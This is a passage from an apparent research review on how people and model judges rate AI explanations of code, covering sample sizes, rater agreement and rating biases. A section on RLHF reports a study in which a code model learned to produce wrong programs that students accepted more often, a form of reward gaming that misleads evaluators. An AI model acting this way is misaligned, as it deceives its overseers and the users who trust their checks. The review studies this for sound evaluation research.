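GPT-4, not a person, scored these explanations. It compared its explanation of the obfuscated file with the accepted explanation of the original, which it had also written, and decided whether the two were roughly similar. The 87% shows that GPT-4 usually described both versions of a program in much the same way, but a detail it got wrong both times would not change the score.

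In a harder test, a computer could check the results. The researchers took 100 winning entries from a contest for the most confusing C program and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a readable version of each. GPT-3.5 produced code for all 100, but only about a fifth of its programs compiled (a computer could turn them into something it can run), and 8 gave the right output. GPT-4 produced code for 76 entries, of which 19 compiled and 4 gave the right output.

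The 4% and the 87% can't be compared fairly, so they don't show that GPT-4 explained code it didn't understand. The contest entries are in another language, and human experts designed them to confuse readers. Rewriting a program also takes skill in writing code, and GPT-4 often declined to try. The two results do show how much the standard matters, because one wrong detail can ruin a rewritten program, while a roughly similar description can pass with several details missing.

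The study also includes a case in which GPT-4 correctly explained code from a piece of malware, then drew a false conclusion from its own explanation. The code encrypted files, and GPT-4's explanation indicated that the encrypted versions went into separate files. When the researchers gave it that explanation and asked whether anything looked malicious, it replied that the code overwrote the original files.

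### Models released in 2025

*Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, a master's thesis by Andersson and Wang (2026), mainly studies how similar models' explanations are. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025, wrote explanations of about 140 words for short Python exercises. Seven students and three professionals then compared six pairs of explanations, each pair from two different models. The researchers chose pairs that scored as relatively different in meaning on an automated measure, so that participants would have differences to compare.

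Participants rated helpfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 3.67 for explanations from a basic prompt and 3.77 for those from a more detailed one. For accuracy, they only chose the better explanation in each pair, so the results don't show whether either was right. Most participants preferred Claude's explanation in three of the six pairs and Gemini's in the other three.

Guelman and colleagues also assessed comments by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, but only by how many words the comments shared with the originals. Their own results show that this measure is a poor substitute for human judgement. They expect newer models to do better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is plausible, but they didn't have people check this.

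### Scores at the top of the scale

| Study | Models that people rated | Programs | Raters | Scale | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacNeil and colleagues | GPT-3 | 13 pieces of web code | Students on the course | 1 to 5 | Matches the code 4.5; useful 3.8 and 3.9 |
| Leinonen and colleagues | GPT-3 | 3 C functions | 954 students | 1 to 5 | Accurate 4.0 (students' explanations 3.78) |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 50 contest solutions | The author of each solution | -2 to 2 | All questions 0.81 and 1.30 |
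| Oli and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 | 5 beginners' programs in 3 languages | 2 graduate students | Yes or no | Correct 93%; complete 82% |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | C, JavaScript and Python files | 4 graduate students | Correct or not | Correct 97.4% |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 | 30 easy Java solutions | 4 experts | 1 to 5 | Clarifies behaviour 3.90, 3.75 and 2.85 (human experts 4.13) |
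| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and a smaller imitator | C and C++ functions; 50 explanations per model | 5 experts | 1 to 4 | Overall 3.14 and 3.00 |
| Lei and colleagues | Granite with GPT-4o-mini | 54 COBOL functions | 2 of the authors | 0 to 1 | Free of hallucination 0.995; covers the comment 0.773 |
| Guelman and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 415 Java classes and methods | 2 of the authors | 1 to 4 | Top score for 58.8% |
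| Andersson and Wang | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 Python exercises | 10 students and professionals | 1 to 5, and comparison in pairs | Helpful 3.67 and 3.77 |

Many of the accuracy scores in the table are close to the maximum. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect, and it matters because a scale can't record improvement beyond its top score. Guelman and colleagues added a score of 4+ to their scale because nearly half of the comments that received the top score of 4 were better than the programmer's own.

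When scores are near the maximum, a better model can also look no better than a weaker one. On correctness, the raters in the study by Oli and colleagues put GPT-3.5 at 97% and GPT-4 at 96%. In the study by Li and colleagues, the same people rated both models on the same 50 solutions, and the gap between the models depended heavily on the question. The models were 0.20 points apart on description and usefulness, and at least 0.68 apart on clarity, understanding and why the solution is correct. If the researchers had asked only for descriptions, they would have concluded that GPT-4 was barely an improvement.

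In the study by Fang and colleagues, no model could have beaten GPT-4 by more than 2.6 percentage points. The answer key consisted of GPT-4's own explanations, so the study could not show that another model had explained a program better.

The high scores may be right, since models probably describe ordinary code accurately most of the time. But many of the programs are common exercises, and we can't tell from an accuracy score whether a model worked through the code or recognised it.

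Some ratings do fall well short of the maximum. In the study by Wang and colleagues, experts rated explanations of functions from real software and mostly gave 3 out of 4, reserving the top level for exemplary work. Fan and colleagues mixed human comments in with the models'. GPT-4 scored 3.75 out of 5 for clarifying behaviour, but human experts' comments scored only 4.13. Without the human comments, a reader would have to guess what score a good explanation gets.

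Ratings for usefulness are also well below the maximum, but they can't be used to measure progress. Students gave GPT-3 averages of 3.8 and 3.9 in 2022, and participants in Andersson and Wang's thesis gave models from 2025 averages of 3.67 and 3.77. The raters and the code were different, and people may have come to expect more from models since 2022.

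## How many raters and how many programs a study needs

If researchers repeated a rating study with different programs and raters, they would get a different average. Leinonen and colleagues had 954 raters but only three functions, while Li and colleagues had 50 programs but only one rater for each. To judge how precise these averages are, we need to know where the variation in scores comes from.

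### Three sources of error

A model explains some programs better than others, so its average rating depends on which programs the researchers sampled. It also depends on who rated the explanations, because raters differ in severity, which is how high or low they tend to score everything compared with other raters. The remaining variation is residual noise, which covers a rater's mistakes and any reaction to a single explanation that other raters don't share.

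Statisticians measure each source by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose researchers draw n programs and k raters at random, and every rater scores every program. The variance of the average score is then:

(program variance / n) + (rater variance / k) + (residual variance / nk)

The square root of this sum is the standard error, which is roughly how far the study's average is likely to be from the average over all such programs and raters. In about 95% of studies, the true average lies within two standard errors of the study's average. With very few programs or raters, the range should be wider than that, because the researchers can't estimate the variances well. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer version of the formula for model judges, with extra terms for things like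 the wording of the prompt.

Adding raters leaves the program term unchanged, and vice versa. In a made-up example, ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 have standard deviations of 0.6 for programs, 0.4 for raters and 0.7 for the residual, so the variances are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.49.

With three programs and 900 raters, the program term is 0.36/3, or 0.12, and the other two terms are each below 0.0002, so the standard error is about 0.35. If the average rating is 4.2, the true average could easily be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.9, even with 2,700 ratings.

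With fifty programs and three raters, the terms are 0.007 for programs, 0.053 for raters and 0.003 for the residual, which gives a standard error of 0.25. Most of the error now comes from the raters. If two of the three are generous, all fifty programs get generous scores. If each program has its own three raters instead, the study needs 150 raters, but the rater term falls to 0.16/150 and the standard error falls to 0.11 with the same number of ratings.

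The table gives some other ways to collect ratings. When each rater scores only some of the programs, and all raters score the same number, one divides the rater variance by the total number of raters and the residual variance by the total number of ratings.

| Programs | Raters | Programs per rater | Ratings in all | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 3 | 2,700 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.36 |
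| 50 | 3 | 50 | 150 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 3 | 50 | 150 | 0.24 |
| 150 | 15 | 10 | 150 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.11 |
| 150 | 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.08 |

Few researchers can train 150 people to score one program each. Having fifteen raters score ten programs each is a realistic compromise that keeps most of the benefit of using 150 raters.

The standard error covers only chance variation in which raters and programs are sampled. If researchers pick easy programs, or if all raters overlook the same mistake, the average will be wrong in a way the standard error doesn't include. Leinonen and colleagues reprint a possible example. The GPT-3 explanation that students ranked lowest for one function was a single sentence saying that the code returns the largest value in an array of integers. Although the explanation is correct and a teacher might well prefer it, about 70 students gave it an average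 of only 3.7 for accuracy, and another 700 would probably have rated it about the same.

### Two studies with opposite designs

In the study by Leinonen and colleagues, each student saw four explanations, so GPT-3's average for accuracy comes from about 1,900 ratings. The average is a very precise estimate for the three functions in the study, but three functions are a very small sample for estimating accuracy on beginners' functions in general. With the invented figures, the standard error of that broader estimate would be about 0.35, and even that is optimistic because the researchers chose the functions rather than drawing them at random.

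The comparison between GPT-3 and the students is more reliable because both explained the same functions. An easy function therefore raises both averages. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than in the other. For accuracy, the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was about 3 in a trillion.

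That figure is far too small, because the test treats every rating as independent, and ratings of the same explanation are correlated. Among GPT-3's nine explanations of the function that finds the largest value, the highest-ranked averaged 4.5 for accuracy and the lowest-ranked 3.7, a gap nearly four times the 0.22 between GPT-3 and the students. A fairer test would compare the average ratings of GPT-3's 27 explanations with those of the students' 27. If the averages for explanations from the same source have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08 and the p-value is about 0.007. GPT-3's lead would probably still be statistically significant, but the evidence for it would be much weaker than the original test suggests.

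Leinonen and colleagues acknowledge that they pooled the ratings. They also looked separately at students who happened to see two explanations from each source, and found similar effects. This check addresses differences between raters, but the study still has only three functions.

In the study by Li and colleagues, each solution's author was the only rater. The fifty programs keep the program term small, but with one score per explanation, nobody can tell a harsh rater from a poor explanation or measure how far raters agree. The precision also depends on how many people wrote the solutions. With the invented figures, the standard error is 0.14 if fifty people wrote one each and 0.22 if five people wrote ten each. Differences in harshness affect the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less, because a harsh author lowers both models' averages.

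### False findings from a few raters

The same mistake is common in research on summaries of ordinary text. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed 95 studies in which people judged automatic summaries. Only 26 fully described how many raters there were and who judged what. Most of the studies that tested for significance used a t-test or a similar method that assumes independent judgements.

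Steen and Markert then simulated studies in which all the summarisers were equally good, so any significant difference was a false alarm. Each study had 100 documents and three judgements of every summary. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in 5% of studies, but when the same three raters judged everything, the rate was about 40%. This happened because a rater who happens to like one system's style will favor it on all 100 documents, and the test counts this as 100 independent pieces of evidence. With 60 raters, the rate was still about three percentage points too high.

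They recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate the differences between raters and between documents along with the differences between systems. A simpler solution is to give each group of raters its own block of documents, average the scores within each block, and compare the block averages.

Adding programs makes the problem worse. In the example with fifty programs and three raters, treating the 150 ratings as independent gives a standard error of 0.08 instead of 0.25. With 500 programs and the same three raters, that estimate falls to 0.03, but the true standard error is still 0.23. Messing found the same pattern with model judges. In simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, simple 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

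### What agreement coefficients measure

Many papers report how far their raters agreed. The plain percentage of matching scores can mislead, because two raters who say "correct" nearly every time will match often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each rater's scores were shuffled at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

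Suppose two raters judge 100 explanations. Both accept 94 of them, and each rejects three that the other accepts, so they agree on 94%. But because each accepts 97%, they would agree on 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03, or 94.2%, by chance. Kappa is therefore about −0.03. If each had rejected half of the explanations and they had still agreed on 94%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.88.

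Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it allows any number of raters and missing scores. On an ordered scale, it can also count a 5 and a 1 as a bigger disagreement than a 5 and a 4. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled. For the 100 explanations above, it is also about −0.03. When nearly all scores are high, shuffled scores rarely disagree, so a few real disagreements are enough to bring either coefficient close to zero.

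In this example, the raters' overall estimate that about 97% of the explanations are correct may still be close. But we can't tell from their ratings which explanations are wrong, because they rejected six in total and no explanation was rejected by more than one rater.

Steen and Markert measured how well raters agreed about single summaries and how reliable their average scores were. Sixty raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence and for freedom from repetition, and sixty more ranked them for each quality. Alpha, which measures agreement between raters, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which is low by usual standards. The researchers also split the judgements into halves that shared no raters and no documents, and compared the average scores each half gave the five sources of summaries. These averages correlated at 0.91 or higher. Most scores for repetition were at the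 top of the scale, which helps explain the low alpha there, but alpha was no better for coherence scores, which were more spread out. The raters did disagree about single summaries, but their disagreements largely averaged out in the scores for each source.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes a review by Amidei and colleagues of ten years of studies that measured agreement between raters of generated text. Almost all the studies fell short of the usual thresholds. Amidei and colleagues, like Haque and colleagues, regard much of this disagreement as legitimate, which is easier to defend for ratings of style than for ratings of accuracy.

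### How many raters for each explanation

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the benefit of averaging several raters. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the explanations. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.4, the average rating has a reliability of 0.67 with three raters, 0.8 with six and 0.89 with twelve. Researchers often aim for about 0.8, which would take six raters per explanation. The formula assumes raters make their mistakes independently.

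This target is much harder to reach when a model's explanations are nearly all equally good. With the invented figures, one rater who scores every program has a reliability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.49), or 0.42. Suppose the model improves and the standard deviation between programs falls from 0.6 to 0.2. One rater's reliability drops to 0.08, only because the explanations differ less in quality, and it takes 49 raters to reach 0.8. Yet the average score becomes more precise, and with fifty programs and three separate raters for each, its standard error falls from 0.11 to 0.07.

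The right number of raters depends on what the study is measuring. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the same statistics to essays, where the aim is to score students. Two human raters and two writing tasks per student gave a reliability of 0.81, and more tasks raised it. In a study of a language model, the model corresponds to the student and the programs to the writing tasks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers benchmarks scored by model judges, also treats the system as the thing to be measured. It argues that treating each item as the thing to be measured answers a question about the quality of the annotation, not about the benchmark.

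### When raters find no errors

Suppose raters check explanations of fifty programs and find no serious error. The model could still make serious errors on 6% of such programs, since the chance of seeing none in fifty would then be 0.94 to the power of 50, or about 5%. The rule of three approximates this calculation: after n programs without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

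If raters find no serious errors in the explanations of 50 programs, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious errors is still about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 programs, again with no serious errors. In the study by Lei and colleagues, only one of the 54 explanations of COBOL functions lost any marks for invented statements. Even if we count that error as minor, the results are compatible with a serious error in one function out of twenty. A bank with 10,000 such functions could have 500 seriously wrong explanations.

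In this rule n is the number of programs, however many people rate each one. If 900 raters find nothing wrong with explanations of three programs, the error rate could still be as high as 63%. (The shortcut fails for so small a number, so this figure comes from the full calculation.)

The rule also assumes that raters catch every error. If they catch half, the limit for fifty programs doubles to about 12%.

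### More programs or more raters per program

For a fixed number of ratings, the variance formula gives a lower variance when the ratings cover more programs. If a different person gives every rating, the rater and residual terms depend only on the total number of ratings, while the program term shrinks as the number of programs grows. The best plan in that case is to collect one rating per program.

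Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this on machine translation. In their data, 13 to 15 systems had translated 181 documents, and three professional translators had marked the errors in each translation. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these judgements. For each pair of simulated studies, they checked whether every significant difference between systems in one pointed the same way in the other. By this measure, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation on half as many documents.

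How the researchers assigned translations to raters mattered even more. Rankings were far more stable when the same translator judged every system's version of a document than when the researchers assigned translations freely. For English to German, stability roughly doubled. A strict translator then lowers every system's score on that document, not just the scores of the systems they happened to be assigned. Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts who knew the task well, and that the study covered only rankings, not the absolute quality of any one system.

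Steen and Markert reached the same conclusion with untrained raters. For the same number of judgements, giving each rater separate documents was never worse for comparing systems than having several raters judge the same ones, and it was usually better.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) give the opposite advice in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*. They fitted statistical models to people's ratings of toxic comments and offensive tweets, then simulated two AI systems predicting such ratings. One matched the human ratings as well as possible, and the other was slightly worse. On one measure, even a study with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could be better than spreading them over more items.

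The measure was mean absolute error, which is the distance between the system's average rating and the human average for each item, averaged over all items. If only three people rate a comment, their average may be half a point away from what a large group would say. Both systems then appear to be about half a point off, and a system that is really a tenth of a point worse looks almost the same as the other. Adding raters per item fixes this, but adding items doesn't, because the distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each system came closer to the human average, more items with fewer raters worked better.

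So the studies differ mainly in what they estimate. Riley and colleagues, and Steen and Markert, wanted each system's average score, and errors in single ratings cancel out in an average. Homan and colleagues needed to know what people think of each item. Most studies of code explanations report an average, so they should spend their money on more programs rather than more raters. A study that tries to identify the wrong explanations, or to check a model judge against people one explanation at a time, needs several raters for each explanation.

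Homan and colleagues treated the ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody rated more than one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In one of its datasets, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The researchers drew simulated studies from this dataset, either picking new raters for each conversation or keeping the same raters throughout, so that a strict rater was strict on every conversation. With 5,000 ratings, keeping the same raters raised the p-value of one comparison from 0.019 to 0.045.

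In another dataset, groups of people rated social media comments in batches of 20. One measure was accuracy, meaning how often a system matched the raters' most common answer. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on this measure from 500 to 2,500. Using one rater per comment kept the number of ratings needed lowest for accuracy, but for mean absolute error the best number was 20 raters per comment, up from 9. Pandita and colleagues urge people who build such datasets to consider using more raters per item, but their results show that this advice depends on the measure.

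### The chance of detecting a real difference

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two chatbots, one of which 65% of all people prefer. A study with 100 participants would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a study with 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time.

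Small studies that find a difference also tend to exaggerate it. With 25 participants, a result is significant only if at least 18 choose the same chatbot, so any study of this size that detects a preference for the better chatbot will report it as at least 72%.

Card and colleagues looked at 117 comparisons from one natural language processing conference in which people had rated text on a scale. Most experiments used three ratings per item and 100 items or fewer. The researchers then used several large sets of ratings to estimate how much items and raters vary, and simulated a typical study with three raters and 100 items. Under the more common, noisier conditions, the simulated study had adequate power to detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, larger than nearly all the differences between models in studies of code explanations.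 Even with less noise, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the five-point scale took ten or more raters for each of the 100 items.

Most of the error in comparing two models comes from raters differing in which model's style they prefer. Differences in rater severity cancel out if everyone scores both models, but these preferences do not. On a scale from 1 to 5, the noisier estimates give the preferences a standard deviation of 0.44. The gap between the models also varies from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.56, and the residual standard deviation is 1.04. With three raters and 100 items, the raters' preferences account for about 86% of the variance of the difference. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the same point about model judges, that adding judges reduces the error from a judge's preference for one system but adding items does not.

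Detecting small differences can take a very large number of judgements. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a calculation for machine translation in which detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale takes 10,000 perfect judgements. They add that the problem grows as models improve, because better models differ less often and in subtler ways.

### Sample sizes for three aims

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items people need to review. The figures below come from the formulas in this section. The figures for averages use the invented standard deviations. The figures for comparisons use the noisier estimates by Card and colleagues and aim for 80% power.

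| Aim, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Programs | Raters | Scores in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate an average to within about 0.4 | 30 | 10, with 3 programs each | 30 |
| Estimate an average to within about 0.25 | 150 | 15, with 10 programs each | 150 |
| Detect a difference of 0.5 between two models | 150 | 15, with 10 programs each | 300 |
| Detect a difference of 0.3 | 150 | 40, with 3 raters per program | 900 |
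| Detect a difference of 0.2 | 300 | 100, with 3 or 4 raters per program | About 2,000 |
| Show that serious errors affect less than 5% of programs | 60, with no errors found | At least 1 per program | 60 or more |
| Show that serious errors affect less than 1% of programs | 300, with no errors found | At least 1 per program | 300 or more |

To estimate an average, researchers should draw programs at random from the kind of code they want to make a claim about, and divide the work equally among as many competent raters as they can train. Thirty ratings from ten people who score three programs each give a more precise average than 150 ratings from three people who all score the same fifty programs.

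In a comparison of two models, each rater should score both models' explanations of the same program without knowing which model wrote which. A study has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as much data.

A pilot is worth running first, because real standard deviations may be quite different from these. If five raters score the same twenty programs, researchers can estimate how much programs vary, how much raters vary and how much noise remains, then put these figures into the formula. Messing recommends the same approach for model judges, and found that a small pilot gave much the same guidance as a full run eight times its size. Scores from a model judge can also reduce the number of human ratings needed. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, they help even if they match human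 scores only modestly well.

A study needs the most programs when it sets an upper limit on the rate of serious errors. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 programs if there are no serious errors, but about 475 if there is one, because the upper limit is then about 4.7/n for n programs. Researchers should write down what counts as serious before the study begins.

Researchers also need to know how many errors raters miss. If a rater catches 60% of serious errors, finding none in the explanations of 300 programs puts the upper limit on the rate of serious errors at 1.7%, not 1%. Two such raters working independently would catch 84% between them, which lowers the limit to 1.2%. If two people check at least some of the explanations, researchers can also estimate what share of the errors one person catches, but the estimate will be too high if both tend to miss the same ones.

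## What raters miss, and whether model judges do better

A second rater can catch errors the first one missed, but not if both miss them for the same reason. Tracing code is slow, and a rater who skips it can judge only whether an explanation sounds right, given the names in the code and its general look. Raters who skip it therefore accept the same plausible mistakes.

*ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a mistake. A Java method named getJobID takes the name of a job and simply returns -1. IBM's Granite model wrote that the method connects to a database and tries to look up the job's ID, which is what most programmers would expect from the name. Anyone who read this method would notice the mistake, but they could easily miss a similar one in an explanation of a forty-line method.

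Suppose 10 out of 100 explanations are wrong. Six contain mistakes that any rater notices, and the other four sound right. A rater who accepts explanations that sound right rejects only the six, so the study reports an error rate of 6%, and four of the 94 accepted explanations are wrong. A hundred raters who judge the same way would agree perfectly and report the same 6%. The four missed errors are also the most likely to mislead a programmer, who will probably read the explanation less carefully than a paid rater did.

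A few raters will notice even a well-hidden error, but whether this helps depends on how researchers combine the verdicts. If 30% of raters would notice a particular error, a majority of three raters rejects the explanation 22% of the time and a majority of nine only 10% of the time, so adding raters makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong. If one objection is enough to have the explanation checked again, three raters catch the error 66% of the time and nine catch it 96% of the time. This rule also produces more false alarms to check.

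### Length, fluency and confidence

The clearest evidence that style hides errors comes from ordinary text, not code. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some texts sound cautious and others authoritative. Crowd workers, who are paid to do short tasks online, marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves.

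| Hidden instruction | Texts with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, which had the most. The researchers' figures are rough because the sample, which also covered two other styles, had only about 60 texts per style. Still, the workers reported far too few errors in all three rows. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably had little time to do so. They earned 60 pence per pair of texts and typically made over £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes on each pair.

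Even when accuracy is a separate question, raters' other impressions affect their answers. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some texts that answered a different request from the one on the screen. The workers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that workers' first impression of a text influences all their other answers. A rater who likes how an explanation of code reads could likewise overrate its accuracy.

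Longer explanations also tend to get higher scores. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had 216 people rate a model's explanations of why a streaming service had recommended a film. The correlation between word count and rating was 0.46, and explanations that were harder to read also scored higher. The best-rated group of explanations came from a prompt that gave the model no information about the viewer's tastes or the recommendation system, so the model had to invent those details, while the worst-rated group came from a prompt that contained the real reason for the recommendation.

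This doesn't prove that padding an explanation raises its score. The explanations that gave the real reason were also the shortest, at about 28 words on average, so the effects of length and content are hard to separate. Participants also judged recommendations for an imaginary viewer, so they had little chance to notice invented tastes. With code, a longer explanation may deserve a higher score because it covers more of what the program does. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings of overall quality rose with length only until the texts became repetitive.

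Studies of programming also suggest that good writing hides errors, though none varies the style while keeping the content fixed. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), twelve participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from the website Stack Overflow. All of them tested some of the code, yet they failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. When the researchers asked why, seven said ChatGPT's thorough, readable and seemingly insightful answers had convinced them. Participants still rated ChatGPT's answers lower for correctness than the human answers, at 3.21 out of 5 compared with 4.41.

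### Training a model on what people approve

Companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people like. If people overlook some kinds of error, this training does not penalize them and may even encourage them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with programs rather than explanations. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem, and they could run it on their own inputs.

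The programs came from a small code model before and after reinforcement learning. In a pilot, students had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. After training, the model was hardly any better at solving the problems, but students accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the increase. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, had fewer of the mistakes that students usually look for, and could pass every test that a student wrote.

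Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for full correctness, and it misled people far less often. The damage therefore seems to come from rewarding what looks right, not from reinforcement learning itself. The study used one small model and ten students, so it can't show how large the effect is in commercial chatbots. The danger could be greater for explanations, because people can test a program by running it, but they have to check an explanation against code they may not have traced.

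Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, had ten marketing and sales professionals read a model's explanations of its own data analyses, with the code hidden. The researchers had corrected the explanations where necessary, so the flaws were in the analyses. Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three participants best at finding flaws earned a bonus. Even so, the participants found no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could lead to bad business decisions.

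These participants weren't programmers, and they were judging an analysis instead of checking an explanation against code. But they noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions, which still matters for ratings of code explanations. If an explanation ignores an edge case, a rater may miss the omission because every sentence can look fine.

### How far model judges agree with people

Researchers can ask a model hundreds of questions for the price of an hour of a programmer's time. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) checked whether a model judge gives the same scores as people. They asked several models nearly the same questions that professional programmers had answered about code summaries for Haque and colleagues, and gave the models a few examples of rated summaries. The table shows the average agreement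 between two raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The models are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Quality | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Completeness | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Conciseness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Similarity to the programmer's comment | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

On accuracy, the models agreed with people somewhat more than people agreed with each other. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could replace one of the three human accuracy ratings for each summary, saving a third of the work. They advise against replacing more than one because models agree with each other so closely that overall agreement would rise even if the ratings were no better.

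Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, got a much worse result for summaries. Two people scored 150 summaries from 12 code models, and the researchers compared those scores with the scores of various model judges. The researchers made the same comparison for programs that the models had written from a description or translated from another programming language.

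| Task | Correlation between the two people | Between people and the best model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Writing code | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Summarising code | 0.74 | 0.26 |

For summaries, a simple measure of word overlap with a reference summary did better than the judges, with a correlation of 0.47. This comparison is a little unfair, because the two people and the overlap measure had the reference summary and the best judges didn't. Wang, Guo and colleagues suspect that the judges failed to mark down summaries that went through the code step by step instead of stating its main purpose. Such a summary may be poor without being false. The correlation of 0.26 therefore shows that the judges used different standards from the two people, but not that they missed false statements.

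Combining several judges may not close the gap. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, had a model score each answer in several ways, for example by reconsidering its first score or comparing the answer with a reference. For written and repaired code, the combined scores agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. They also tested summaries, but their abstract doesn't report the same result for those.

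The results of Ahmed and colleagues and of Wang, Guo and colleagues don't necessarily conflict. Ahmed and colleagues used summaries from an older, weaker model, whose faults were probably easier to spot. They also gave their judges examples of rated summaries, which would have shown what the raters wanted. The judges in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much better at following code, so they would probably find more false statements, but that alone wouldn't make them better at judging what people want from a summary.

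A model judge can have the same weaknesses as a human rater. Wardatzky and colleagues had 14 models rate the explanations of film recommendations, and the models' ratings correlated with length at 0.51, slightly more than people's did. The models also gave their lowest ratings to the group of explanations that gave the real reason. The researchers conclude that neither people nor models reliably notice invented content.

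### Why agreement doesn't show that either is right

Ahmed and colleagues reprint a summary that three programmers and GPT-4 all strongly agreed was accurate. The method it describes goes through a registry, a list of plugins (add-ons to a program), and checks whether one has a given name. The summary reads "checks if the plugin contains the given plugin name". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the method looks for the plugin in the registry, not for a name inside a plugin. The raters may have read "the plugin" as a slip for "the plugin registry", but a developer who read the summary literally would misunderstand the method.

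In the study by Wen and colleagues, a full set of tests showed which programs were correct, so the students' verdicts can be compared with the truth as well as with each other. The verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but at only 0.49 with the full test results. They correlated at 0.59 with an automatic check that ran just the two easiest tests. Someone choosing an automatic substitute for the students by how well it matched their verdicts would therefore have picked the two easiest tests over the full set.

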